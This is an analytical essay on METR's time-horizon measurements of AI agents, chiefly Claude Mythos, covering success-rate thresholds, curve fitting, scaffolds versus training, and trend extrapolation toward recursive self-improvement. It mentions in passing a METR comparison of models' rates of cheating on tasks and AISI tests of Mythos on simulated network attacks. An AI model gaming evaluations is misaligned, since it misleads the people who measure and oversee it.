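By the autumn, the people who were worried had better evidence than one point on a graph. METR, with access to information that outsiders don't have, investigated how much Anthropic's AI was speeding up the company's research. It concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably caused most of the difference. Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the result at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive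 self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones, which then do the same). He reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

Cotra read the report as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Wildeford stressed that companies have stronger models than the ones they release, and that the acceleration is visible only when those are included. Relying on unreleased models also limits the evidence. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't fully check the part of the argument most relevant to whether the pace will last.

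Marcus, Wildeford and METR have no real quarrel over the 16-hour figure itself, which all of them can accept as an imprecise estimate of 50% success on software tasks. They part on four questions about what follows from it:

- Is success half the time enough to matter, or does a model have to be reliable before its horizon means much?
- Did the gains come mainly from better models, or from the tools and scaffolds around them?
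- Was Mythos on trend, and how long can the trend continue?
- Does progress on software tasks carry over to other kinds of work?

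## Whether a 50% success rate is too low a bar

Marcus complains about reliability, and he replied to Wildeford that the same tasks would still be hard enough at a stricter pass rate. Both points depend on how Mythos does at success rates above 50%. METR publishes only one time horizon for a success rate in that range, 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80%, but its formula gives a horizon for any success rate.

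### What METR's curve implies at 95% and 99%

Barry set out the formula in March 2026, in a note on modelling choices for METR:

p-horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Here p is the success rate written as a fraction (0.8 for 80%), the p-horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that success rate, and h is the model's 50% horizon. β (beta) is the steepness of the model's curve. The larger it is, the narrower the range of task lengths over which success drops from nearly always to nearly never. METR fits h and β separately for each model, choosing the pair that best matches its successes and failures.

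METR assumes that a model completes a task of length t with probability 1/(1 + (t/h)^β). Setting that probability equal to p and solving for t gives the p-horizon, h((1 − p)/p)^(1/β). The fraction (1 − p)/p is 1 at 50%, so the 50% horizon is h. The fraction is 1/4 at 80%, 1/19 at 95% and 1/99 at 99%.

METR's data include an estimate of 1,044.78 minutes (about 17.4 hours) for Mythos's 50% horizon, although METR reports it only as "at least 16 hours". The 80% horizon is 186 minutes, 5.6 times shorter. That ratio implies a β of about 0.80 in the formula, which then gives horizons of about 27 minutes at 95% success and 3.4 minutes at 99%.

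A model that completes two days' work half the time would then reach 99% reliability only on jobs of a few minutes. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and small changes to the starting figures alter it a great deal, so it supports Marcus less strongly than it seems to. METR's interval for the 50% horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. If the 80% horizon stays at 186 minutes, the 99% horizon is 18 minutes when the 50% horizon is 8.5 hours, and 14 seconds when it is 55 hours. The two horizons would actually move together to some extent, so these are not error bars. For a given 80% horizon, the method also has the odd effect of making Mythos look worse at short tasks the better it is at long ones.

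### Why these figures can't be trusted

Kwa explained the oddity in his January note for METR. Each curve has only two adjustable numbers, so the method does not fit the top and bottom separately, and a model that gets better at tasks it rarely completes can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. He called the 80% figure "kind of an afterthought". A 99% horizon for Mythos would depend heavily on its results on tasks hundreds of times longer than that horizon.

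Failures on very short tasks cause a different distortion. METR's curve predicts almost certain success on them, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. If the curve predicts 99.9% and the model manages 90%, the fit incurs a large penalty, which the fitting procedure reduces by flattening the whole curve. Flattening lowers the task length at which the curve crosses 80% and raises the length at which it crosses 50%.

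Barry demonstrated the effect on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time. He changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon fell from about ten to a little over four.

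He also tried eleven other ways of drawing the curve. Some let success level off just below 100%, some reduced the influence of surprising failures, and some averaged results for tasks of similar length. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Errors in the task lengths probably also make the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short. Barry's rough correction for them lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raises their 80% horizons by about 20%, though he couldn't rule out that the errors have no effect. In one check, however, leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, shortened most recent models' 80% horizons.

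METR's standard curve probably overstates recent models' time horizons at 50% and understates them at 80%, so some of the gap Marcus sees between the two graphs comes from the method. He could fairly reply that the failures Barry removed were real, and that failing easy tasks is what he means by unreliability. But those failures happened on tasks of a few minutes, and METR's curve lowers its estimated success rate on tasks of several hours because of them.

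The 80% horizon is less sensitive than the 50% horizon to the shortage of very long tasks, but more sensitive to the choice of curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, summarises an analysis by Jonas Moss in which the 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a task of typical difficulty for its length or an average over easy and hard tasks of that length.

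Mythos's time horizons at 95% and 99% success, 27 minutes and 3.4 minutes, are also hard to interpret. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that tasks become steadily harder for AI as the logarithm of human time rises. They found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, a range that includes both horizons. If a 25-minute task is barely harder for a model than a 4-minute one, the model's success rate should be almost the same on both, and the exact length at which it drops below 99% means very little.

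Measuring a 99% horizon directly would take a much larger set of tasks. Kwa estimates that METR would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths, whereas the current suite has 228 in total. His estimate is consistent with a standard calculation, in which a model that fails 1% of tasks has about a 5% chance of completing 300 different ones without a failure. A smaller set could easily miss the failures. Repeating the same tasks doesn't help much, because a model's attempts at a task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if METR's fitted success rates were right and each run were independent.

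Measuring a 99% horizon would also require tasks with almost no faults. If 2% of them had broken instructions or faulty scoring, even a perfect model would reach only 98%, and METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. METR adds that the tasks would need to be very short, which makes it harder to design them and to measure how long people take.

People would struggle with this standard too. Barry mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. At that rate, a person would have a very short 99% horizon and no 99.9% horizon. Marcus doesn't say how people would do at the success rates he wants METR to use.

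### Ord's constant failure rate

Before any of these reanalyses, Toby Ord of the University of Oxford had proposed a simpler curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, with task length measured by how long a human would take. Each agent then has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-hour task. Ord suggests that long tasks may be chains of steps in which any single failure ruins the result, and that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes.

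His model has one adjustable number where METR's has two, and he judged that it fitted the 2025 data about as well. It also implies fixed ratios between the horizons. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing one stretch of work without failing, its chance of completing three equally long stretches is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. The 80% horizon is therefore about a third of the 50% horizon. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth.

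Applied to the same 17.4 hours for Mythos, the two curves give very different results:

| Success rate | METR's curve | Ord's constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17.4 hours | 17.4 hours |
| 80% | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 90% | 68 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| 95% | 27 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 99% | 3.4 minutes | 15 minutes |

The 80% row favours METR's curve only because METR's own estimate for Mythos went into it. If Barry is right that the standard method tends to make 50% horizons too long and 80% horizons too short, the true ratio is closer to Ord's third. Other tests also provide some evidence for a third. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' performance on tasks to estimate how long those tasks take people, puts the best models at about 40 minutes for 80% success and about two hours for 50%.

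Ord has since changed his mind. In a February 2026 post that Zhao quotes, Ord concludes that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on, which would mean that an agent that got through the first few hours had a better chance of getting through the next few. But Zhao shows that METR's curve can't establish this. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for a model and half are hard, and that its risk of failure per hour stays constant within each task. As tasks get longer, its success rate on the hard half soon gets close to zero and can't fall much further, while its success rate on the easy half keeps declining slowly. The overall curve flattens out, just as it would if the risk declined within each task.

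Zhao therefore looked at repeated runs of the same task. If failures are random slips, a model will often succeed on one run and fail on the next, but if some tasks are beyond the model, repeated runs will mostly have the same result. Zhao's main tests gave no clear evidence of a declining risk for any model in METR's data. They suggest a rising risk for the five strongest models in the older of two datasets, under assumptions that the data can't verify. That result disappears in the newer dataset when Zhao uses only tasks with actual human timings. Nobody yet knows the right shape for the curve, so the lower rows of the table could be wrong by a large factor in either direction.

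### Whether progress is slower at 80%

If horizons keep doubling, later models will complete with 99% reliability the tasks that Mythos completes with 50%. On METR's curve, the 99% horizon for Mythos is about 300 times shorter than its 50% horizon, a gap of a little over eight doublings. On Ord's curve, the gap is about six doublings. Closing it would take two to three years if horizons double every four months, and three and a half to five years if they double every seven. Marcus's objection would then only imply a delay. But he thinks current methods may never fix problems such as hallucination, in which case success rates could level off below 99%.

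The time horizon at an 80% success rate shows no sign of levelling off so far. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days at 80%, compared with 207 days at 50%. *BRIDGE* reports that the 80% horizon doubles every six or seven months, about the same as at 50%.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) focuses on 80% success in its own tests of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI's November 2025 estimate of the doubling time was 8 months at both 50% and 80% success. By February 2026, the estimate at 80% was 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than that trend implied. AISI also estimated the doubling time of METR's 80% horizons since late 2024 as 4.2 months without Mythos and 4 months with it.

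Alex Albert of Anthropic pointed out that Mythos's 80% horizon was more than twice the next best model's. Anthropic makes Mythos, but METR's data support his claim. The 50% horizon grew by a little under half from Opus 4.6 to Mythos, so Mythos was further ahead of its rivals on the stricter 80% measure that Marcus prefers. It was also ahead of forecasts. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, noted that the superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had expected 80% horizons of three to four hours only by the end of the year.

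Some of that lead could come from fewer slips on very short tasks. When Barry removed such slips from Opus 4.6's record, its 80% horizon nearly doubled, though its results on long tasks were unchanged. If the same happened with Mythos, the gain in reliability would be real, but it would apply to jobs of a few minutes, not three hours.

The agreement between 204 and 207 days is also weak evidence of reliability, because the 50% and 80% trends come largely from the same information. Barry found that METR's method predicts unseen results best when all models share one value of β, and Nguyen and Fithian found the same on 11 of 12 measures. If β is the same for every model, each model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the two trends must match exactly.

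METR expects time horizons at a 99% success rate to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are so alike. That is a reasonable guess, but it extrapolates from two points on one fitted curve to success rates where METR has no usable data. Marcus is right that nobody has the data at 95% or 99%, but he also has no evidence that progress has stalled at those rates.

### When half is enough

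Whether 50% is a low bar also depends on what happens after a failure and how long it takes to check the model's work. Suppose a job takes a person 16 hours, a model gets it right half the time, and the person has to redo every failed job from scratch. If checking takes two hours, the person spends an average of ten hours per job instead of 16. If checking takes eight hours, using the model saves no time.

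Software is often closer to the first case, because a programmer can run the program and see whether it passes its tests. A commenter on Marcus's essay said that most developers who use Claude Code already work this way, keeping what succeeds and throwing out the rest. METR supplies a scoring program with each task, but a company with a similar job would have to write its own tests or have someone read the code.

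If nobody checks the work, the harm from a mistake matters most. Each job handed over saves 16 hours. At 50% success, this stops being worthwhile once an average failure takes more than 32 hours of work to put right. At 98% success, Kwa's standard for critical work, the limit rises to 800 hours. An error in a payroll system or a medical record can easily be worse than that. The reader who commented on Marcus's essay put the threshold for unsupervised commercial use at between 95% and 99.9%, depending on the field.

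Trying again can make up for a low success rate, but only if the failures are random. GPT-5, for instance, had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. Suppose it succeeded half the time on those, always on another third and never on the rest. A single attempt at each task would then complete 50% of them overall. Five attempts at each would raise that to about 66%, and further attempts could not raise it above 67%. If it instead had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, five attempts at each would complete about 97%.

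The same pattern makes the model more dependable than "50%" suggests. Someone who gives it the same sort of job every week will soon learn whether the model can do it, and if it can, it will probably keep succeeding. Zhao cites an estimate by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of succeeding in all four of four runs is about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If each run were independent and every task followed Ord's model, it would be four times shorter. Much of the 50% success rate therefore reflects a mix of tasks that the model consistently can or can't do, rather than the erratic performance Marcus takes it to show. This consistency is little help with a new kind of job, because nobody knows in advance whether the model can do it.

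An attacker can often manage with a success rate well below 50%. In AISI's tests, the newer version of Mythos completed one simulated network attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Nobody was defending those networks, so a failed attempt wasted only computing time, whereas a failed attempt against a real target might alert the defenders. Still, a 30% success rate on a complete attack is already high for anyone worried about misuse.

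The people METR hired to time its tasks also failed often. Ord estimates from the original paper's data that they succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half and more than 20% of tasks that take 12 hours. Kwa warns that they often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task's difficulty, so these rates are not a fair measure of how professionals do in their jobs. Still, they are a reason not to assume that people normally succeed 95% of the time on tasks like these.

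### How much headroom is left

Marcus was right that there was room left on METR's own tasks at 80% success. Mythos's 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes is well inside the range that the suite covers. It would have to double about 2.4 times to reach 16 hours, the point at which METR considers its 50% horizons unreliable. Counting from Mythos's announcement in April, that would take until early 2027 if the horizon doubled every four months, and until late summer 2027 if it doubled every seven.

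The 80% measure would probably run out of room sooner than that. If a model had an 80% horizon of 16 hours and a curve as steep as Mythos's, it would complete the suite's longest tasks, at 30 hours, about 70% of the time. METR would then see too few failures to tell where the curve lies. Nguyen and Fithian wrote in October that the graph had ended with Mythos, so nobody had used the 80% measure's remaining room to extend it. This doesn't prove that the measure had stopped working, because METR has limited capacity and skips models for various reasons.

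AISI's tests show that a test can become too easy even at a strict success rate, which Marcus said would not happen to METR's. Only six tasks in AISI's set take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos completed all six on every attempt, even with a low limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. Requiring 80% or even 95% success would not have restored a measurable limit on those tasks. But six tasks is a small sample. A model that could do only 61% of such tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing six different ones, so the result doesn't show that Mythos is 95% reliable at long cyberattacks.

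METR could not measure progress in the "even more headroom" that Marcus sees at a 95% success rate. Mythos would surely fall short of 95% on METR's long tasks, but the suite is too small and has too many faulty tasks to show by how much, or whether the next model had come closer. The number and quality of the tasks would limit the measurement, rather than their difficulty. Raising the bar to 80% gave METR perhaps a year in which it could still measure progress.

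## Whether the gains come from the model or from the tools around it

In the May essay, Marcus says only that symbolic tools (code interpreters, verification and harnesses) "likely" explain much of the recent progress. He had been more definite in his newsletter on 11 April, where he wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling" but because it is neurosymbolic, and told investors that adding some symbolic AI can do much more than scaling alone.

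### The evidence from Claude Code

Marcus's evidence came from the source code of Claude Code, which Anthropic had accidentally released. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging, according to *Anthropic's 512K Line Code Leak Reveals AI Engineering's Future*. Marcus focused on print.ts, which he describes as a 3,167-line kernel at the centre of the program. Much of it is a large if-then conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting. He calls this pattern matching, which language models are supposed to be good at, and infers that Anthropic did not trust a model to do it reliably.

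The leak shows that Claude Code contains a lot of conventional software, but not how much that software improves the results. One branch might catch a mistake by the model, while another might only handle a lost network connection. Marcus himself calls the symbolic part "a mess", and a reader of the newsletter took the same enormous function as a sign of bad programming. Measuring what the code contributes requires running the same model with and without it.

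Cal Newport made a similar argument on his podcast a few days after Marcus's essay, in *Is AI About to “Eat Everything”?* (Newport, 2026). By his account, AI companies improved their models until the summer of 2024 mainly by pre-training, which teaches a model to predict missing pieces of human text. When that stopped producing clear leaps, they moved to post-training, which tunes a finished model on narrower problems with known answers, and programming was a natural choice. Then, over the following year or so, they built elaborate coding harnesses full of hand-written rules, which Newport compares to the expert systems of early AI. He considers the harnesses the main reason for the steep part of METR's graph, and says that METR tests each model with the best harness it can find.

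Newport gives the model more credit than Marcus does, because post-training changes the model itself.

### Tools, scaffolds and training

The items on Marcus's list work in different ways. A code interpreter is a tool that runs programs the model writes during a test and returns the exact results. The scaffold gives the model its tools and controls what input the model gets at each step and when it has to stop. Anyone can remove the interpreter or swap the scaffold without altering the model.

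"Verification" can mean something similar, as when an agent runs a project's tests before submitting its work. But companies also use verification in training, where they give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and the training procedure adjusts the neural network to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. The checker is ordinary symbolic software, but after training the model no longer needs it and keeps what it learned in any scaffold.

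If better scaffolds produced the gains, an old model in a new scaffold should nearly match a new model, and the new model should lose most of its lead in a simple scaffold. If training produced them, the new model should keep its lead in both scaffolds. A larger network would also keep its lead, so comparing scaffolds can't show whether the gains came from scaling or from training with automatic checks.

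### What METR runs the models in

METR makes most of its measurements with two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. METR describes ReAct as a very simple loop in which the agent takes an action, sees the result and takes another. Triframe is more complicated: before every action, one subagent advises on strategy, several others propose actions, and another group compares the proposals. Triframe then carries out the highest-rated one. METR has not tuned either scaffold for a particular company's models.

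OpenAI's Codex is also a loop much like ReAct, with a better tool for editing files. Claude Code is built around a simple loop too, but its main agent can start subagents to search the code or plan the next steps. Both products have far more elaborate instructions than METR's scaffolds, including to keep to-do lists on long tasks. Each company has also optimised its product for its own models.

People sometimes suspect that METR underrates models by not using products like Claude Code and Codex. In February 2026, METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. It then resampled the results many times, as it does for its confidence intervals. Claude Code gave Opus 4.5 a longer time horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, while Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so even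 Triframe's apparent lead could be due to chance.

The products may have done no better because METR runs them without a user, whereas programmers mostly use them interactively and can correct their mistakes. In the transcripts, GPT-5 in Codex would finish by offering to do more, though there was no user to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found only at the last step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

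METR also considered whether its comparison had been unfair to the products. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens in both scaffolds, and its results in Claude Code were still improving near that limit, but raising the limit to 32 million barely changed the time horizon. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of the model that might use Codex better, although it doubted that this would more than double the horizon. It admits that its adaptations of both products were rough. The comparison is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for the products on METR's tasks, but METR could easily have missed a modest one. Its earlier trials, including one of Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025, had found no major improvement either.

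### Which scaffold Mythos had

METR's time-horizon page does not name the scaffold it used for Mythos Preview. METR writes there that it tries each new model on a small set of practice tasks, then chooses a suitable scaffold from candidates that include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex. ReAct is the most likely choice, though the evidence is not conclusive. In preliminary tests, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, and Claude Code showed no advantage. In a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also compared the model's rate of cheating with that of public models it had run in "our ReAct agent harness".

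Newport is wrong to treat the graph as a measure of products like Claude Code. METR looks for a scaffold that suits each model and considers Claude Code, but most of the points come from METR's own general-purpose scaffolds. The if-then rules in print.ts did not affect those results. If METR used a different scaffold for Mythos, its own comparison gives little reason to think that this added many hours to the model's time horizon.

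Anthropic reports in the Mythos system card that long-running autonomous harnesses brought out more of the model's coding ability, while the benefits were less clear when people worked with it interactively, partly because some found it too slow. But even METR's simplest loop lets a model work autonomously, so this finding is no reason to credit the gains to Claude Code's hand-written rules.

### Changing one thing at a time

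METR has also tested models under two sets of conditions for a practical reason. When METR (2026) replaced its testing system, Vivaria, with another called Inspect, it ran five models in both on the same older tasks. The change affected the prompts and other details of the scaffolds as well as the software that ran the tests. The estimated 50% horizons were:

| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
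| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

Switching between the Vivaria and Inspect evaluation systems changed a model's horizon by a factor of about 1.5 at most. Within Inspect, the horizon grew 45-fold from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria, which METR takes as evidence that they were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold, but this effect is much smaller than the 45-fold rise, so scaffolds can't explain most of the recent growth. The earliest part of the trend is less well controlled, because models did not all have the same scaffold within each system and METR had to make larger changes for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

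Results from similar tests outside METR are mostly consistent with this. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects scores for fixing bugs in real software. With mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8% of the problems and Opus 4.5 solved 76.8%. Across different scaffolds, GPT-4o's scores ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, whereas those of Opus 4 and 4.5 together ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. The scaffold seems to matter less for stronger models, though they also have less room to improve on this test.

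*LoLBench* (2026) uses much harder tasks, on which the best agents succeed 14% of the time. Claude Opus 5 reached that score in both Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent. For the four models that ran in every scaffold, scores varied about 2.6 times as much between models as between scaffolds. That ratio depends on the choice of models and scaffolds, and adding one very weak model would raise it. The tie at 14% is better evidence because it involves Claude Code, the product that Marcus credits with the advance.

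The harness matters more in other tests. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, another set of software tasks, in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. It also cites a leaderboard on which one model's score changed by nearly 48 percentage points between harnesses. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that Anthropic's models did clearly better in Claude Code than in mini-SWE-agent, as did OpenAI's models in Codex. The models searched and ran code up to twice as often in their makers' harnesses. Someone who compared an old model in a bare harness with a new one in Claude Code would therefore attribute to the new model some of the gain that came from the harness.

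These results need not contradict METR's, since the tasks differ and METR compared the products with scaffolds it had already gotten to work well. Some very large gaps may also reflect a bad scaffold rather than a good one. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), for example, 13 attempts failed because two scaffolds gave the agent a different copy of a program from the one the grader used. Fixing a faulty scaffold can greatly raise a good model's score without giving the model new abilities.

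Researchers have also improved harnesses while leaving the model unchanged. In *Self-Harness* (2026), a model analyzes records of its own runs and proposes changes to its harness, and the system keeps only the changes that do not lower the model's scores. Three models improved on all three benchmarks, so Marcus is right that better software around a model can raise its performance. But the starting harness was minimal, and some of the accepted changes may suit only those benchmarks. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) describes a harness that raised the overall score but left the agent less able to solve harder problems. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which evolving a harness did not reliably beat giving the original agent several attempts with the same computing budget.

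*What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?* (2026) is the most direct test of hand-written expertise. It compares agents that experts designed for questions about databases with a general coding agent. With OpenAI's o3, a specialised agent was more accurate on one benchmark and used fewer tokens. With newer models, the general agent was more accurate and used fewer tokens. On a second benchmark, the general agent scored more than 35 percentage points higher with GPT-5.6 than with o3. The stronger models did better without the expert rules, which is the opposite of what Newport's account of coding harnesses would predict.

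### What is left of the neurosymbolic claim

Marcus counts any system that calls code as neurosymbolic. By that definition, he is right about METR's agents, which could already run code in the original 2025 paper. He later wrote on X that he sees the labs' use of such tools as a success. Many of the agents would surely do much worse without a computer. But a tool that both old and new models had can't by itself explain why the new ones did better. The newer models must have used it better, and that skill is in the neural network. An early version of the time-horizon paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), attributes the progress to better reasoning, better tool use and greater reliability.

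Training with automatic checks is still the most plausible way that symbolic tools could have contributed to METR's trend. It fits the concentration of progress in programming, and its gains would persist if the scaffold changed. If it caused most of the rise, Marcus would be right that pre-training larger models was not enough, but wrong to look for the cause in Claude Code's if-then rules. Companies can also scale up such training with more computing power, so symbolic tools and scaling are not really alternatives. This does not settle whether the resulting skills extend to work that no program can check.

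Training and scaffolds also affect each other. According to *SlopCodeBench* (2026), companies train their best models for their own scaffolds rather than for general ones. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) reports a small experiment on the effect of such training. Inside a scaffold with a ten-step limit, an ordinary 7-billion-parameter coding model scored zero on a programming task, while a version fine-tuned for agent work scored 24.5%. Without the scaffold, the ordinary model scored 52.9% and the fine-tuned one only 5.9%. Because the fine-tuned model did so much worse without the scaffold, testing it alone would make the scaffold look essential, even though training had created the dependence.

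To separate the effects of training, model size and tools, researchers would need versions of one model from before and after training with automatic checks, and larger and smaller models with the same training. They could then run each version with and without a code interpreter, in both a simple scaffold and Claude Code. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends changing either the model or the scaffold while keeping the other fixed. Outsiders can run the scaffold comparisons on public models, but only Anthropic has the versions of Mythos needed for the rest. Model size is a serious alternative explanation for the gains. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos results, draws on leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of larger models. If the leak is accurate, Mythos is an awkward example for Marcus's argument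 against scaling, though a larger network and more training with checkers could both have contributed.

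## Whether Mythos was on trend and whether the trend can last

Marcus disputed that Mythos was a sudden leap, saying it was "not actually far off trend" on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). He also objected to extending METR's line, arguing that hardly anything keeps doubling. These claims need separate evidence, because a model can be on a trend that is about to flatten, or well above one that will continue for years.

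### What the index measures

Epoch AI builds the *Epoch Capabilities Index* with item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who took different tests. Each model gets a capability C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If C equals D, the model should score 50%. Epoch fits all the values together so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the real ones. It can then compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the two sets of benchmarks.

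The leading models have gained points on the ECI at a fairly steady rate. Epoch estimates the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam repeats a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon, so 14 points a year is roughly a doubling every 4.3 months. A straight line on the ECI therefore corresponds to exponential growth on METR's graph.

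Nobody knows whether each ECI point stands for the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale with equal units, like degrees Celsius. Without such a scale, "a big leap" and "on trend" both depend partly on the choice of tests. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, adds that people design new benchmarks in response to the latest models and train models in response to benchmarks, which might by itself tend to produce straight lines. The ECI can show that Mythos scored unusually high for its date, but it is weaker evidence of how much more Mythos could do than earlier models.

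### The chart that Marcus cites

Anthropic computes its own version of the index, which METR calls the AECI. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. On Anthropic's chart, Mythos was above the earlier trend, with large error bars. Anthropic warned that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model's score precisely, and that it did not know whether later models would continue to improve at the same pace.

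Marcus seems to be citing Naam's attempt to convert Anthropic's score to Epoch's public scale. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Naam had Claude Opus do the conversion, and the result made Mythos look less impressive. The article's author had not checked the conversion but suspected errors, because the chart's score for Claude 3 Opus did not match the public one, although most of the others did.

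One wrong score for a model from 2024 would not change Mythos's position on the chart much. The bigger problem is that any conversion has to match the two scales on older models and then assume the match still holds for more capable ones, for which Anthropic had few benchmarks. Naam's chart may well be right, but it is weak support for a claim that Marcus states without qualification.

### Sixteen hours or eighty-seven

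On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted that the model would have a 50% horizon of about 16 hours. Donahue took 19 models that already had a METR result, gave each a capability score similar to the ECI, and fitted the logarithm of the time horizon to that score. A straight line and a curve fitted to the 14 models released since OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 both put Mythos at about 16 hours. When Donahue left out one model at a time and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was 9% to 11%.

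A month later METR reported at least 16 hours. The match is less impressive than it looks, because Donahue also tried six kinds of curve on all 19 models, and their predictions ranged from 7.7 to 27 hours. Five of the six fell within METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. On the 80% horizon, his straight line came close, predicting 2.7 hours against METR's 3.1, but his curve predicted only 1.4. His estimates were also for the version that Anthropic announced, while METR had tested the weaker early checkpoint.

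His forecast suggests that Mythos was about as good at METR's tasks as its other results implied. It doesn't show whether Mythos was a jump, because the formula estimates a model's horizon from its score without using dates. The same score would have given 16 hours in 2024 or 2028.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* does consider dates. Anthropic had fitted two straight lines to its scores, one before and one after a chosen break. With the break at Opus 4.5, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28.

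The article gets its title from the second calculation. Two months at 4.28 times the usual pace is about 8.6 months of ordinary progress. The author estimates that time horizons had been doubling roughly every three months since 2024, so 8.6 months is 2.86 doublings. Starting from Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours, 2.86 doublings gives 87 hours.

The author also read the scores off Anthropic's chart, about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos. An eight-point gain would normally have taken about six months. Six months is two doublings, which gives a horizon of 48 hours, a little over half the headline figure. Mythos almost alone determines the slope of a line that starts at Opus 4.6, so the steepness mostly reflects how surprising that one model was.

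Even the top of METR's interval is well below 87 hours, though the early checkpoint makes this an imperfect test. Anthropic's own research tasks gave some support for a large jump. Anthropic equated the pass mark on three of them with 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 met none of these marks and Mythos met two. But Donahue cautions that these are narrow tests with a graded score, and that METR measures something different.

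According to the jump analysis, Mythos was probably an outlier. Anthropic announced Opus 4.7 nine days later, and it fell on the earlier trend line.

### On trend compared with what

METR's graph has two plausible trends, the original doubling time of 207 days and a shorter one since 2024. The shorter doubling time is about three months according to the jump analysis and four according to Newsroom America, so 105 days, or three and a half months, is a fair middle value.

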